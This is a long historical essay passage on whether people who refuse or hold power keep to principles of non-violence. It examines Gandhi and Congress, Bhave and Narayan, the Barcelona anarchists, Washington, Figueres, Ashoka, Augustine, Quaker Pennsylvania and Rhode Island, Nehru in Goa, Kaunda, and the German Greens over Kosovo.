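By the 1930s Gandhi thought state power was especially dangerous. In *Gandhi's interview with Nirmal Kumar Bose*, from November 1934, he said that the state represents "violence in a concentrated and organized form". He argued that a person has a soul and may come to give up violence, but the state is a machine that can't give it up because it owes its existence to violence. He therefore wanted the rich to hold their wealth in trust for the poor, rather than have the state seize it.

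Bose asked about an heir who owns paintings that matter to the nation and is likely to sell or ruin them. Gandhi agreed that the state could take the paintings, provided it used as little violence as possible. He then said the same about any property owner who failed as a trustee.

Gandhi feared the state more than rich men, but he was still willing to use it against them when persuasion failed. This goes beyond the defensive form of the principle, because an heir to a fortune has not coerced anyone. A government could follow the rule of minimum violence and still coerce a great many people, because the rule lets the government decide how much violence is necessary.

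### Congress in office

In 1937 the Indian National Congress, the party that led the independence movement, won provincial elections and formed governments in seven provinces. Its ministers had courts, prisons and police, though British governors could overrule them. Gandhi held no office but advised the ministers in his weekly paper, *Harijan*.

In *Civil Liberty*, an article from October 1937, Gandhi rejected the view that ministers pledged to non-violence could not punish anyone. He had found no way to avoid punishment entirely, and he said that ministers could not ignore people who incited violence. But he also said that a minister who had to call in the army would be politically bankrupt. He described the new constitution as an unconscious challenge to Congress to prove that its non-violence was sincere.

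The ministers soon needed the laws they had once opposed. In December 1937, according to *Provincial Autonomy 1937–1939 and Free Speech Controversies*, the government of the United Provinces warned against "irresponsible language" by activists. A newspaper that supported the warning sympathised with ministers who now had to enforce a law they had been proud to break.

By March 1938 Congress ministers had used both the police and the army. In *Our Failure* Gandhi wrote that Congress had failed to the extent that it had relied on them, but that the ministers could not have done otherwise. He thought that after 17 years of practising non-violence, Congress should have had hundreds of thousands of unarmed volunteers ready to stand between rioters and die if necessary. He believed that a few hundred such deaths, or perhaps a few thousand, would end the riots for good.

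If the ministers really had no alternative, the failure happened years earlier, when nobody trained the volunteers. This is a better answer to the argument that power creates a duty to use force than denying that force is ever needed, because someone who expects to hold power can prepare other ways of stopping a massacre before one begins. But it does not help a minister who faces a riot tonight and has only police to send. It is also unknown whether the volunteers would have worked, since Congress never raised them on that scale.

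*Mahatma Gandhi* reports that the ministers resigned in 1939 on Gandhi's advice, after Britain declared India at war without consulting them and would give no assurance about the country's future. Their quarrel was with Britain, so the resignations are not evidence that they disliked using the police.

### Borrowing the Viceroy's power

Gandhi faced a smaller test himself that year in Rajkot, one of the states that Indian princes ruled under British supremacy. He fasted to make Rajkot's ruler keep a promise of reform, and he also asked the Viceroy, Britain's representative in India, to intervene. The ruler could have ignored the fast but could hardly defy the Viceroy, and an arbitrator soon decided in favour of Gandhi's side.

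Gandhi then condemned what he had done and renounced the award. In *The Lesson from the Disciples*, Thomas Weber (1994) quotes him admitting in May that he had played "a double game", and in June that relying on the Viceroy to influence the ruler had been "an act of pure violence".

Gandhi had got the Viceroy to coerce the ruler for him, and it worked. He then publicly acknowledged this and gave up the award he had won. Giving it up is better evidence for his principle than anything he said about mice and cats. The evidence is still limited, because he used the Viceroy's power before he came to regret it. By then the award was also worth less, because the ruler's side was obstructing it.

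### Independence

British rule in India ended in August 1947 with the country's partition into India and Pakistan. Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims killed one another in enormous numbers. Shortly before 20 August, an American professor, Stuart Nelson, asked Gandhi why Indians who had won independence more or less peacefully could not stop a civil war by the same means.

According to *Non-violence and free India*, Gandhi said he had mistaken passive resistance, "a weapon of the weak", for satyagraha, his term for non-violent resistance that tries to convert an opponent. He said Indians had gone on hating the British while pretending to resist them without violence. When the British left and the parties had to divide power, he said, that hatred came out and Indians turned on each other. In Gandhi Ashram Sevagram's *My Non-violence* (1960), he explains that people had followed him because they had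 no other way to face British arms.

In *Gandhian Nonviolence and Passive Resistance*, Ostergaard makes the same distinction in terms of coercion. Passive resistance is meant to compel an opponent to act against his will, while satyagraha is meant to persuade him. If most of Gandhi's followers practised passive resistance, they never held a principle of non-coercion that they could later abandon.

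Gandhi had given this explanation before the massacres, writing in 1938 that people who are non-violent because they have to be keep violence in their hearts and "simply await opportunity for its display". The massacres seem to confirm this, but they are weak evidence about people who had accepted his teaching, because many of the killers had never followed him. Partition also gave people new reasons to fear their neighbours just as the authorities who might have protected them were breaking down.

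The new Indian government is more useful evidence, because it included people who had spent years in the movement. In *Passive Resistance versus Non-violence*, from late November 1947, Gandhi complained that Indian statesmen had attacked British military spending for more than two generations, but were spending more now that they were free, and nobody in the legislature objected. The old criticism had presumably been partly about who controlled the army and who paid for it, but it had sounded like opposition to arms, and it disappeared within months of the critics getting an army.

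### Kashmir

In October 1947 several thousand armed tribesmen, with indirect support from Pakistan, invaded the princely state of Kashmir. Its ruler joined India and asked for help, and Indian troops flew in to defend the capital, Srinagar. Gandhi had no part in the decision. Open's *The Mahatma and Kashmir* says that his colleagues did not keep him informed, and that he later said he knew only what was in the newspapers.

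A month earlier, Gandhi had said in *Post Prayer Speeches* that he would follow a different path if he were in charge, because he had no army or police under him. He added that nobody would support him.

Gandhi's statements about Kashmir differ on whether India should have sent troops. In a *Harijan* article of 9 November, reprinted in *Problem And Solution*, he wrote that the government was right to rush troops to Srinagar and that he would not shed a tear if they died there like the Spartans. But in a speech on 5 November, which appears in *Firm on Non-violence*, he said that he did not approve of the use of arms. He said that India should have sent only unarmed help, and that the Kashmiris should have died at their posts without raising even their fists. He added that he could admire the defenders' courage without sharing their beliefs, and that he could not impose his own on the Cabinet.

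Gandhi's secretary, Pyarelal, thought Gandhi was using two standards. In a passage in *War and Ahimsa* (Kannan, 2020), Pyarelal says the government did what the world considers right, but that this was not Gandhi's way. On this reading, which accounts for most of what Gandhi said, a government that believes in armies should use its army to defend people who ask for help, while a believer in non-violence should do something else.

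Kannan suspects that Gandhi compromised, and decided not to let his creed stand in the way of saving Kashmir. The best evidence is a remark Gandhi made about a hypothetical army of 100,000 tribesmen. If a handful of people died fighting it to protect women and children, he said, they could be called "non-violent in spite of their using arms". He had long preferred violence to cowardice, but still called it violence. Here he seems to have widened nonviolence to include the defenders he admired. Two days before his death, he told the journalist Vincent Sheean that he could not deny that events in Kashmir had his "tacit consent".

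It is hard to tell how much power Gandhi had given up, because he may have had more than he said. In January 1948 he fasted in Delhi to stop attacks on Muslims. During the fast, the government released 550 million rupees that it had been withholding from Pakistan because of the war in Kashmir. So he could still influence the Cabinet on some issues, but he never fasted against the war. He may have thought such a fast would be coercive, as he had judged his fast at Rajkot to be, or he may have thought the war was justified.

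When the British editor Kingsley Martin asked him about this, Gandhi replied that "the truly non-violent man could never hold power himself" and would draw his influence from the people he served. This is close to Tolstoy's view, though Gandhi went on to imagine a non-violent government whose voters did not want an army. He also said that if he had been the leader of Kashmir, he would have raised an unarmed force. Perhaps he would have, since he had suffered greatly for his principles, but he had never been responsible for a city as an army approached.

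### Dissolving Congress

On 29 January 1948, the day before he was assassinated, Gandhi drafted a new constitution for Congress. In *His Last Will And Testament*, Gandhi (1948) argued that the party had won political independence and had outlived its use as a propaganda vehicle and parliamentary machine. India's roughly 700,000 villages still needed social, moral and economic independence, so he proposed that Congress disband and become a Lok Sevak Sangh, an association for the service of the people.

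Gandhi's draft only later became known as his "last will", and The Quint warns against reading too much into that title. Writers disagree about his reasons for the draft. In a summary of the *Draft Constitution of Congress, 1948*, the political theorist Anthony Parel says Gandhi concluded from watching politicians after independence that they cared more about personal gain than about service. A writer named Mahajan, whom Counterview (2019) quotes, thinks disillusionment was only part of the reason, because Gandhi had been discussing the party's future for more than a year and wanted to adapt it to a new situation.

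On either reading, Gandhi did not propose that India have no government. Under the draft, Congress would not compete with political parties, so other parties would have governed. The plan would have kept Congress workers away from the police and the army, but both would still have existed. Gandhi expected a struggle to establish civilian control over the army, and he was asking the country's strongest civilian organisation to leave office before that struggle was over. Quakers in colonial Pennsylvania had made a similar choice when they left the assembly during a war.

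Congress did not disband. It governed India for the next 29 years, and in 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's government took Goa from Portugal by force.

### Bhave and Narayan

Two of Gandhi's best-known followers left party politics for social work. Starting in 1951, Vinoba Bhave walked from village to village, asking landowners to give land to the poor. Jayaprakash Narayan, a former socialist leader, joined him. In the 1970s they disagreed over whether to confront the Indian state, and the Gandhian movement split. Thomas Weber wrote in 1994 that it had still not recovered.

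Bhave thought the resistance Gandhi had used against the British had little place in a democracy. He said satyagraha in a democracy could never be a form of pressure and had to rely on a change of heart. This principle is stricter than Gandhi's because it rules out strikes and blockades as well as armed force.

Narayan had tried Bhave's method. He settled in Musahari, an area of Bihar, to work on a campaign in which whole villages pledged to hold their land in common, but he found that many of the pledges were bogus. He came to believe that a mass movement could not observe complete non-violence, so he adopted the more modest aim of "social change through peaceful people's power". Gandhi had predicted in 1930 that if he survived the freedom struggle he might have to fight non-violent battles against his own countrymen, and Narayan liked to quote this prediction.

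In 1974 Narayan led mass protests against the state government of Bihar, and then against Prime Minister Indira Gandhi (no relation to Mohandas). She declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and had him arrested. Her party lost the election in 1977. Narayan helped choose the next prime minister but took no office himself. The new government collapsed in two years.

Bhave and Narayan could each criticize the other's results. Bhave coerced nobody, but landlords who did not want to give up their land mostly kept it. A critic cited by Weber blamed the failure partly on Bhave's refusal to approve of resistance. Narayan helped remove a government that had imprisoned its opponents, though many of them in response to his campaign. Their dispute also depends on whether Niebuhr was right that non-violent pressure coerces, because if it does, Gandhi had been breaking his own principle since 1920,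 and if it does not, Narayan kept to that principle.

### What a refusal can reveal

Refusing power is a real sacrifice, and usually a sign that the leader feared something, such as becoming cruel, losing a civil war or ruining his reputation. It does not show how he would have used the power, and it may even count slightly against him. A leader who suspects he might give in to the temptation to coerce people has more reason to fear having an army, and so is more likely to refuse one, than a leader who is sure he never would. Similarly, a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet is more likely to have a problem with drink.

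Tolstoy and Gandhi are difficult cases because neither was ever able to command an army. Three other refusals of power came from people who had much more force available and did not object to using it. These cases can therefore help distinguish giving up power from pacifism.

### Barcelona, 1936

Spain's anarchists wanted to abolish the state. Frazer and Hutchings explain that many anarchists also believed only non-coercive means could bring about a non-coercive society. The Spanish movement, however, had a long history of armed revolt. In July 1936 much of the army rose against the elected government. In Barcelona, members of the anarchist trade union, the CNT, fought the rebels alongside loyal police and defeated them in two days. The CNT members seized tens of thousands of rifles and controlled the streets.

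Lluís Companys, the president of Catalonia, invited the anarchist leaders to his palace. According to one of them, Juan García Oliver, he told them that the city was in their hands and offered to resign if they did not need him. García Oliver wanted to take power. Delegates at a CNT meeting rejected the idea, partly because it would have meant an anarchist dictatorship. They also worried about foreign intervention and about dividing the opponents of the military rising. They left Companys in office and joined other parties on a committee to run the militias.

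The committee soon controlled the police, the food supply and the war effort, so the anarchists were doing much of the work of a government without calling themselves one. They also continued to use force. Armed patrols, which included many CNT members, arrested and killed suspected enemies. Historians count more than 8,000 people killed behind the lines in Catalonia during the war, most in the first months, and anarchists were responsible for a large share.

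In September the CNT joined the Catalan government. On 4 November four of its members became ministers in the national government, and García Oliver, as minister of justice, planned labour camps for prisoners. They said that the war required them to join, and that staying outside would leave their militias without weapons and influence. The union's newspaper added that the government no longer oppressed workers and would oppress people even less now that the CNT belonged to it, although anarchists had said for decades that changing who governed could not make government less oppressive.

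Rivals took the power that the anarchists had refused. In May 1937 the police tried to seize Barcelona's telephone exchange from the CNT, and several hundred people died in the fighting that followed. The anarchist ministers asked their own side to stop fighting, and within weeks they were out of the government. Taking power in July 1936 might have gone worse, since the CNT was much weaker in other parts of Spain and might have lost the war sooner. But the anarchists kept to their refusal for less than four months, and coercion continued throughout.

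### Washington, 1783

George Washington commanded the American army for eight years in the war of independence from Britain. He believed that soldiers should obey elected civilians, but he did not object to using force.

The temptation for George Washington to seize power was greatest before he resigned. In March 1783 his officers, who had gone months without pay, were camped at Newburgh, New York. An anonymous letter urged them to threaten Congress with the army. Washington met them and talked them out of it. A year earlier he had angrily rejected a colonel's suggestion that he should become king. By the time he returned his commission to Congress on 23 December, most of the soldiers had gone home, so he gave up little power that he could still have used. Even in March he could not have been sure of controlling 13 states with an unpaid army.

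Washington said he gave up his command because he had finished the work Congress had assigned to him. He also wanted to go home, and he cared a great deal about his reputation. Congress kept control of the army. In 1789 he returned to power as the first president, and in 1794 he sent about 13,000 militiamen against a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania. He gave up power again in 1797.

Washington twice gave up power over his fellow citizens, but throughout those years he held much closer to overwhelming power over the people he enslaved at Mount Vernon. They could not vote, sue him or lawfully leave. When Ona Judge escaped in 1796, he tried to get her back, and he freed the people he owned only in his will. Someone who judged him by his resignation would have learned almost nothing about how he treated people who, unlike his fellow citizens, could not vote or bear arms.

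### Costa Rica, 1948–49

José Figueres, a Costa Rican farmer and politician, started a war to defend an election result. In February 1948 the opposition candidate, Otilio Ulate, won the presidency, and the outgoing Congress annulled the result. Figueres raised an army and won in about six weeks. By the usual estimate, around 2,000 people died.

He then agreed with Ulate that a junta would govern for 18 months before Ulate took office. Figueres headed the junta, which ruled by decree. It nationalised the banks, outlawed the Communist Party and set up special courts to try members of the old government. On 1 December 1948 Figueres abolished the army and struck the wall of its headquarters with a sledgehammer. A week later his allies won only 4 of the 45 seats in the assembly that was to write a new constitution. He handed over the presidency in November 1949, as he had promised.

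Figueres said that a small country needed schools and a police force more than it needed soldiers. He also had political reasons for abolishing the army. The old one had fought for his opponents, and a new one might have overthrown him. His security minister tried to overthrow him in April 1949 even though there was no longer an army. Figueres gave up less power by abolishing it than a ruler who depended on an army would have, because he still had armed supporters. Handing over the presidency is better evidence of restraint. He had armed force on his side, his party had just lost badly, and his successor was a conservative who opposed much of his programme.

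Unlike Washington and Gandhi's Congress, Figueres also left his successor without an army. Ulate inherited a police force, and the 1949 constitution banned a permanent army, so later presidents had none to use against their opponents. Figueres governed under the same limit when he returned as president after the 1953 election.

But the country still needed someone to defend it. Exiles invaded from Nicaragua ten days after the army's abolition, and again in January 1955. Both times Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, a regional alliance whose strongest member by far was the United States. During the second invasion, the United States sold Figueres four fighter planes for a dollar each.

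## Believers in non-violence who governed

Gandhi thought that a truly non-violent man could never hold power. Several people who believed in something close to non-violence have held power, or have had a ruler willing to use force on their behalf. They could not leave hard decisions to others, as Gandhi left Kashmir to the Cabinet, so their conduct tests the principle more directly than a refusal of power does. But hardly any of them believed in absolute non-violence, and it would be unfair to accuse the rest of betraying it.

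### Ashoka after Kalinga

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. In about 262 BC, eight years after his coronation, his armies conquered Kalinga, a country on the east coast. He later had his account of the war carved on rocks around the empire. In Dhammika's translation, *The Edicts of King Asoka*, he says that the war killed 100,000 people, that many more died of other causes, and that his side deported 150,000. He felt deep remorse, and wrote that even a thousandth of those losses would now pain him. He had decided that the best conquest was conquest by Dhamma, the spread of moral teaching.

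Ashoka was already the strongest ruler in the region when he renounced conquest, so he did not adopt the principle out of weakness. He ruled for another thirty years, and there is no record of him attacking another country. He did not invade the Cholas and Pandyas in the far south, though he could probably have beaten them. He told his officials to assure people beyond the border that he wanted them to live without fear of him.

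Ashoka was less gentle with people inside the border. In the edict expressing his remorse, he also reminded the forest peoples of his empire that he could still punish them. In the translation published by World History Commons, he wants them to give up their crimes and so "escape execution". This is a threat, and therefore coercion, though he presumably saw it as ordinary law enforcement. He doesn't say what the crimes were, and they may have been robbing travellers or just resisting his rule.

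Ashoka also kept the death penalty. Eighteen years after the war, he gave condemned prisoners a three-day stay so that their relatives could appeal or the prisoners could prepare for the next world. By then he had granted amnesties 25 times, and he ordered judges to stop imprisoning people without cause. His edicts mention soldiers only in passing, but he must have kept an army to hold such an empire together.

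Ashoka also kept Kalinga. In his edicts, he doesn't offer to restore its independence or let the deported people go home. At two sites in Kalinga he put up edicts telling his officials to treat people fairly, but the edict expressing his remorse is missing from both. Some historians suspect he thought it unwise to apologise to people he had conquered and still ruled.

Ashoka kept a narrow principle, against new wars of conquest, while he had the power to break it. It is less clear how much he gave up by doing so. His dynasty already held most of the richest land in India, and another war might have brought little profit. He also believed that gentleness worked. Near the end of his reign he wrote that persuasion had done much more than regulations to stop people from harming living creatures. A ruler who believes this has less reason to use coercion. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ashoka's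 own proclamations, and as Dhammika acknowledges, nobody knows how well his reforms worked or how long they lasted.

### Augustine and the Donatists

Augustine of Hippo first believed in persuasion, but gave it up when he decided force worked better. When he became a priest in 391, Roman North Africa had two rival churches. The Donatists had broken with the Catholics early in the century because they thought a bishop of Carthage had been tainted by people who collaborated with persecutors. A passage on Fish Eaters describes a letter from 392 in which Augustine, hoping to make peace with the Donatists, promised that Catholics would rely on reason and Scripture and would not appeal to people's fear of the civil power.

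About twelve years later, when gangs allied to the Donatists were attacking Catholic clergy, Augustine wanted limited help from the state. In his Letter 185, written in about 417 and published in translation by New Advent, he recalls that he and some other bishops wanted the emperor to fine Donatist clergy ten pounds of gold, and only in districts where Catholics had suffered violence, rather than ban Donatism. They hoped people would then be free to join either church without fear. This was roughly the defensive form of the principle, although a clergyman could be fined for violence he hadn't committed.

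The bishops' envoys arrived too late. Other bishops had already complained to the emperor, including one whom Donatists had beaten and stabbed at his own altar. In 405 the emperor banned Donatism altogether, with fines for its followers and exile for its clergy.

By 408 Augustine was defending the ban. In *Letter 93* he explained why to Vincentius, the leader of a small group that had split from the other Donatists. He had originally opposed forcing anyone into the church because he feared it would fill up with heretics pretending to be Catholics, but his colleagues changed his mind with examples. His home town had once been entirely Donatist, had become Catholic out of fear of the laws, and now detested Donatism. He reported that converts now thanked God for this fear. Some said they had long wanted to change churches but had been afraid of their neighbours. Others had remained Donatists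 from habit, or had never looked into the question until the law frightened them into it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People outside the true church are in danger of damnation.
2. Fear cannot make them believe, but it can make them listen, and it can break the hold of habit or of threatening neighbours.
3. Many people who listen come to believe sincerely.
4. So it is kinder to frighten them than to leave them alone, just as it is kinder to tie up a man delirious with fever than to let him run to his death.

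Augustine concluded that coercion should be judged by whether people are coerced into something good or bad, not by "the mere fact of the coercion." He also thought motive mattered, arguing that Pharaoh and Moses both afflicted the Israelites, but Moses did it out of love. He required that fear come with teaching, because frightening people without instructing them would look like tyranny.

Vincentius objected that the apostles had never asked a king to act against the church's enemies. Augustine replied that no king was a Christian in their day. He also dismissed the gentleness of Vincentius's own group, which was too small to hurt anyone, remarking that "no wild beast is said to be gentle" just because it has no teeth or claws. This criticism of untested restraint applies equally to Augustine. When he made his promise in 392, Donatists outnumbered Catholics in Hippo, and the authorities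 were doing little to enforce the existing laws against them.

Augustine's evidence was also weaker than he thought. The grateful converts were living under the law that had converted them, and anyone who resented it had good reason to keep quiet. In Letter 185 he admits that most of those who held out longest joined at first only in "feigned reconciliation", as he had once feared. He says that most of them came to believe after hearing enough sermons, but he had no way of checking.

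Even if every convert had been sincere, a side constraint would still have forbidden the coercion, because it applies whether or not coercion succeeds. Augustine held his early rule, as he later remembered it, because he predicted that force would produce false Catholics. Once he stopped believing this, he had no reason to keep the rule. Any principle that depends on force being ineffective has this weakness, and its holder is most likely to discover that force works after becoming strong enough to try it. Ashoka's faith in persuasion might have been open to the same refutation.

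Another difficulty is that every church thinks it is the true one. French Catholics cited Augustine in the 1680s to justify forcing Protestants to convert, and the philosopher Pierre Bayle replied that the same argument would entitle Protestants to force Catholics. Augustine would have answered that the Catholics were right, but that answer doesn't help someone decide which side can safely be given an army.

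Augustine always rejected some kinds of force. He was glad that the law of 405 did not impose the death penalty, and he later asked officials to spare Donatists who had confessed to killing a priest. But in *Letter 93* he mentioned, with apparent approval, that the penalty for pagan sacrifice was death.

### Quaker Pennsylvania

The Quakers, a Protestant group that began in England in the mid-1600s, also started out weak. English authorities jailed thousands of them. William Penn, a Quaker, obtained Pennsylvania from King Charles II in 1681 and set up its government the following year. Quakers controlled the elected assembly until 1756. By the 1740s they were at most about a third of the population, but other colonists kept voting for them.

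The Quakers who governed Pennsylvania objected to war but not to coercion in general. They ran courts and prisons, and in 1718 their assembly extended the death penalty to about a dozen crimes, including burglary. The same law allowed Quakers to hold office without swearing oaths, which their religion forbade, so it was partly a bargain with London. In about 1740 the assembly explained that it would hang a burglar but not shoot an invader because a burglar knows he is doing wrong, while an enemy soldier may think he is doing his duty.

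Penn bought land from the Delawares even though the king had already granted it to him. The colony lived in peace with its Native neighbours for about seventy years, although the settlers were soon numerous enough to have taken the land by force, as settlers did elsewhere. But in 1737 Penn's heirs cheated the Delawares out of a large tract in a deal known as the Walking Purchase.

The assembly's main difficulty was that Britain kept asking it to help pay for wars. Its answers changed gradually:

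- In 1693 it voted money after the governor promised that it would not be "dipt in blood".
- In 1709 it refused to pay for 150 soldiers to invade Canada, but offered Queen Anne a present of £500.
- In 1711 it gave £2,000 for the queen's use. Isaac Norris, a leading Quaker, said that what she did with the money was her responsibility.
- In 1745, when the governor asked for supplies for Louisbourg, a captured French fortress, it voted £4,000 for "bread, beef, pork, flour, wheat or other grain".

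The governor spent much of the £4,000 on gunpowder. Benjamin Franklin, the assembly's clerk, describes this in *Defense of the Province*, a chapter of his autobiography. When advisers urged the governor to reject the grant, he said he understood very well that "other grain" meant gunpowder. Nobody has shown that the assembly had gunpowder in mind when it chose those words, but according to Franklin, it never objected to the purchase.

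Quakers defended these grants by saying that subjects owe taxes to their ruler, who is responsible for how he spends them. That argument is reasonable for a general tax, since nearly every government spends some of its revenue on soldiers. It is much less convincing when the assembly grants money in response to a request for military help and everyone knows where it will go, because the assembly is then paying other people to fight.

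Penn had done something similar by appointing deputies who were not Quakers and could deal with military matters. Franklin tells a story he heard from Penn's secretary, James Logan. As they sailed to America, an armed ship seemed to be chasing them. Penn and the other Quakers went below, while Logan stayed on deck to man a gun. The ship turned out to be friendly, and Penn scolded Logan for preparing to fight. Logan replied that Penn could have ordered him below, but had been willing enough to let him stay when there seemed to be danger.

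In a 1741 letter, Logan argued that all government rests on force, and urged Quakers who could not vote for defence to stop standing for election. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to have the letter read out. John Fothergill, a Quaker doctor in London, thought the argument ignored differences of degree. Correcting a child and cutting an enemy's throat both take force, but someone who accepts the first doesn't have to accept the second. Fothergill's reply shows that a Quaker could consistently run a police force, but it didn't help the assembly decide what to do about an invasion.

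Franklin concluded from a vote in his fire company that only one Quaker in 22 sincerely opposed defence. The company, which had 22 Quakers among its 30 members, was deciding whether to support a lottery for a gun battery. Only one Quaker turned up to oppose it. Eight more sat in a nearby tavern, ready to vote in favour but hoping they wouldn't have to, because their elders might find out. But Franklin counted the 13 who stayed away as supporters, and he badly wanted the battery.

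In 1755 the Delawares and Shawnees, now allied with the French, began attacking settlers on the frontier. The attacks forced the assembly to act, and it created a volunteer militia and voted £55,000, much of it for defence. Twenty prominent Quakers warned that many of their members would refuse to pay the tax. In the spring of 1756 the governor declared war on the two tribes and offered a bounty of 130 Spanish dollars for a man's scalp and 50 for a woman's. Six Quakers resigned from the assembly in June, and others declined to run again. Four more resigned after the autumn election, and Quakers never regained control of the assembly.

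Franklin said that the Quakers chose "rather to quit their power than their principle". That seems a fair description of those who resigned, but they were also under pressure. Their opponents had asked London to bar all Quakers from the assembly by requiring an oath, and the British government wanted them to step aside during the war. Some Quakers stayed in politics and supported the war.

The war continued after the Quaker politicians left office. But a group of Quakers formed an association to make peace, raised money for gifts, and helped bring the Delawares to negotiations that eventually settled their claims over the Walking Purchase. They may have done more to end the fighting this way than they could have in office.

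Pennsylvania's Quakers had much greater power over the people they enslaved than over the Delawares or the French. Many of them owned slaves, including Penn. In 1758 their yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold people, and in 1776 it banned slaveholding. So for more than ninety years, many members of a community that agonised over gunpowder held people by force. But no law or revolt compelled the community to change, and members gave up valuable property when it did. I know of no better evidence in the colony's history that a principle can restrain people from coercing those who cannot resist. It also suggests that the restraint may come several generations late, after long campaigning by a minority.

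### Rhode Island in King Philip's War

Quakers had faced an earlier test in Rhode Island, whose government they dominated in the 1670s. In 1660 English Quakers had denied "all bloody principles and practices". *Walking in the Way of Peace* (2001), by the historian Meredith Baldwin Weddle, describes how Quakers in New England tried to apply this during King Philip's War of 1675–76. The war was between English settlers and Native peoples led by Metacom, whom the English called King Philip.

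In 1673, two years before King Philip's War, Rhode Island's government exempted people with religious objections from all military duties and required no civil service in their place. It also tried to prevent the war. John Easton, the Quaker deputy governor, met Metacom in June 1675 and proposed arbitration, but fighting broke out within days. Easton's account appears in *The Quaker Peacemaker and King Philip*.

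The Quaker governors stayed in office and took part in the war. Among other measures, they had soldiers transported to battle, and some fellow Quakers rebuked them for trusting in "carnal weapons". According to Redeem TV's *Bearing and not bearing the sword*, Quakers in office passed the first law for conscientious objectors, "and then they went to war".

Rhode Island did less than its neighbours. It raised no colony-wide army, left much of the fighting to local councils, and did not act inside other colonies. In *To Looke to Our Selefs* (2001), a chapter of the same book, Weddle finds no written evidence that the Quakers' peace principles limited the government's decisions, apart from the exemption. The government cited the cost, its rights against the other colonies, and its reluctance to break promises to the Indians. Still, the colony's limited role looks like the influence of pacifism,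 and many historians have taken it that way.

Outsiders can easily mistake poverty for principle, which is another reason to ask what a restrained government would have done with more money. The exemption is better evidence of principle, because the Quakers could have forced everyone to fight when they badly needed men, and they chose not to. They seem to have believed that non-violence was a matter for each person's conscience and that a government still had a duty to protect the colony and punish wrongdoers. After Quakers lost their dominant position in the elections of 1677, the new government repealed the exemption.

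### Nehru and Goa

Jawaharlal Nehru went to prison nine times for his part in Gandhi's campaigns, but he was never a pacifist. In his 1936 autobiography he wrote that non-violence could not be a creed for Congress, only a policy to be judged by its results. After independence his government fought in Kashmir, and in 1948 it took the princely state of Hyderabad by force. He still insistently urged countries to settle their disputes peacefully, which irritated other governments.

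Portugal had ruled Goa, on India's west coast, since 1510 and refused to discuss leaving. In August 1955 several thousand unarmed protesters crossed the border, and Portuguese forces shot more than twenty of them dead. Nehru told parliament that India had ruled out force. He discouraged further marches and relied on diplomacy and an economic blockade, neither of which worked.

By late 1961 Nehru had changed his mind about using force in Goa. Portuguese troops had fired on Indian boats, an Indian election was approaching, and African nationalists were complaining that India's patience with Portugal made their struggle harder. On the night of 17 December, Indian forces invaded Goa and two smaller Portuguese territories. They outnumbered the Portuguese by roughly ten to one and won in under two days. About fifty soldiers and sailors died. The Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, had ordered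 his men to fight to the death, but his governor surrendered.

India told the United Nations that it had not committed aggression. It argued that Goa had always been part of India and that the Portuguese had been the aggressors for 450 years. This argument used the defensive form of the principle, but it counted a centuries-old conquest as the first attack. The claim had some merit, since Portugal had taken Goa by conquest and gave its people no free vote on who should rule them. But India did not hold a vote before invading either. If a conquest in 1510 can justify a war in 1961 as defense, a great many other countries could justify starting wars on the same grounds.

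Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974, and the new government recognised India's rule over Goa that year. Perhaps India could have gained Goa without a war if it had waited another thirteen years. Nehru could not have known this, and the delay would have been hardest on the Goans, who would have remained under Portuguese rule.

### Kaunda and the Lumpa Church

Kenneth Kaunda, unlike Nehru, adopted non-violence out of personal conviction. He was a missionary's son who admired Gandhi and led the campaign for independence in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. Some of his supporters burned schools and blocked roads in 1961, but he kept urging them not to use violence. He became prime minister in January 1964, with independence due in October.

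Kaunda's party was already in conflict with the Lumpa Church, which a prophet named Alice Lenshina had founded in the 1950s. Lenshina told her followers to keep out of politics. Local party activists tried to make them buy membership cards, and both sides burned houses and killed people. Church members moved into their own fortified villages. The government ordered them to go home, but they refused, partly because they were afraid of their neighbours.

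In late July 1964 church members killed policemen who had come to one of the villages. Kaunda sent in troops. The church's followers fought mostly with spears, axes and old guns, and some believed their faith would protect them from bullets. They also massacred villagers in reprisal raids. At least 700 people died within a few weeks, most of them church members. Kaunda banned the church, and Lenshina spent most of the rest of her life in detention. Thousands of her followers fled to the Congo.

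Kaunda said that he had to restore order and protect people from the church's attacks. By late July that was probably true, and many more villagers might have died if the government had done nothing. His earlier conduct is harder to defend. Kaunda led one of the two sides in the quarrel as well as the government that was supposed to settle it, and his party had been pressing people to join when they only wanted to be left alone. A leader who shared Gandhi's beliefs might have disciplined his own activists first. Kaunda made some attempts to calm them, but he did not do enough.

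Kaunda had been in office for only six months when the fighting began, and the state of emergency declared during it stayed in force for 27 years. His government used the emergency powers to detain opponents without trial, and in 1972 he made Zambia a one-party state. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to fully explain his use of coercion. In *Kaunda on Violence* (1980), he explained why he had come to support armed struggle against white rule in neighbouring Rhodesia and no longer thought pure non-violence was possible for someone in government.

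Kaunda allowed a free election in 1991 after protests and a failed coup, lost badly, and left office. He had given up Gandhi's principle long before, yet he did not use the army to stay in power. He might have kept some of his old convictions, or he might have doubted that the army would obey.

### The German Greens and Kosovo

The West German Greens made non-violence one of their four founding principles in 1980, alongside ecology, social justice and grassroots democracy. The party grew partly out of protests against nuclear weapons and wanted to dissolve NATO. Its first programme allowed self-defence, so its commitment to non-violence was not absolute, but few members can have imagined that they would one day help to bomb another country.

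The wars in Yugoslavia divided the German Greens. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, which the United Nations had declared a safe area. Joschka Fischer, a leading member, wrote to the party asking whether pacifists could accept the victory of brute force. Most of the party still opposed sending German troops to fight.

In October 1998 the Greens entered the national government for the first time, as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and Fischer became foreign minister. Serbian forces were attacking Albanians in Kosovo, and talks failed. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authorisation from the UN Security Council. German aircraft took part, flying the country's first combat missions since 1945.

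The Greens held a special congress in Bielefeld on 13 May. Police had to protect the hall from demonstrators, and someone threw a bag of red paint at Fischer, bursting his eardrum. In his speech he said he had drawn two lessons from German history: never again war, and never again Auschwitz. He meant that a party could not honour the first by ignoring the second. He also warned that an unlimited halt to the bombing would encourage the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, and said he would not implement one even if the congress voted for it.

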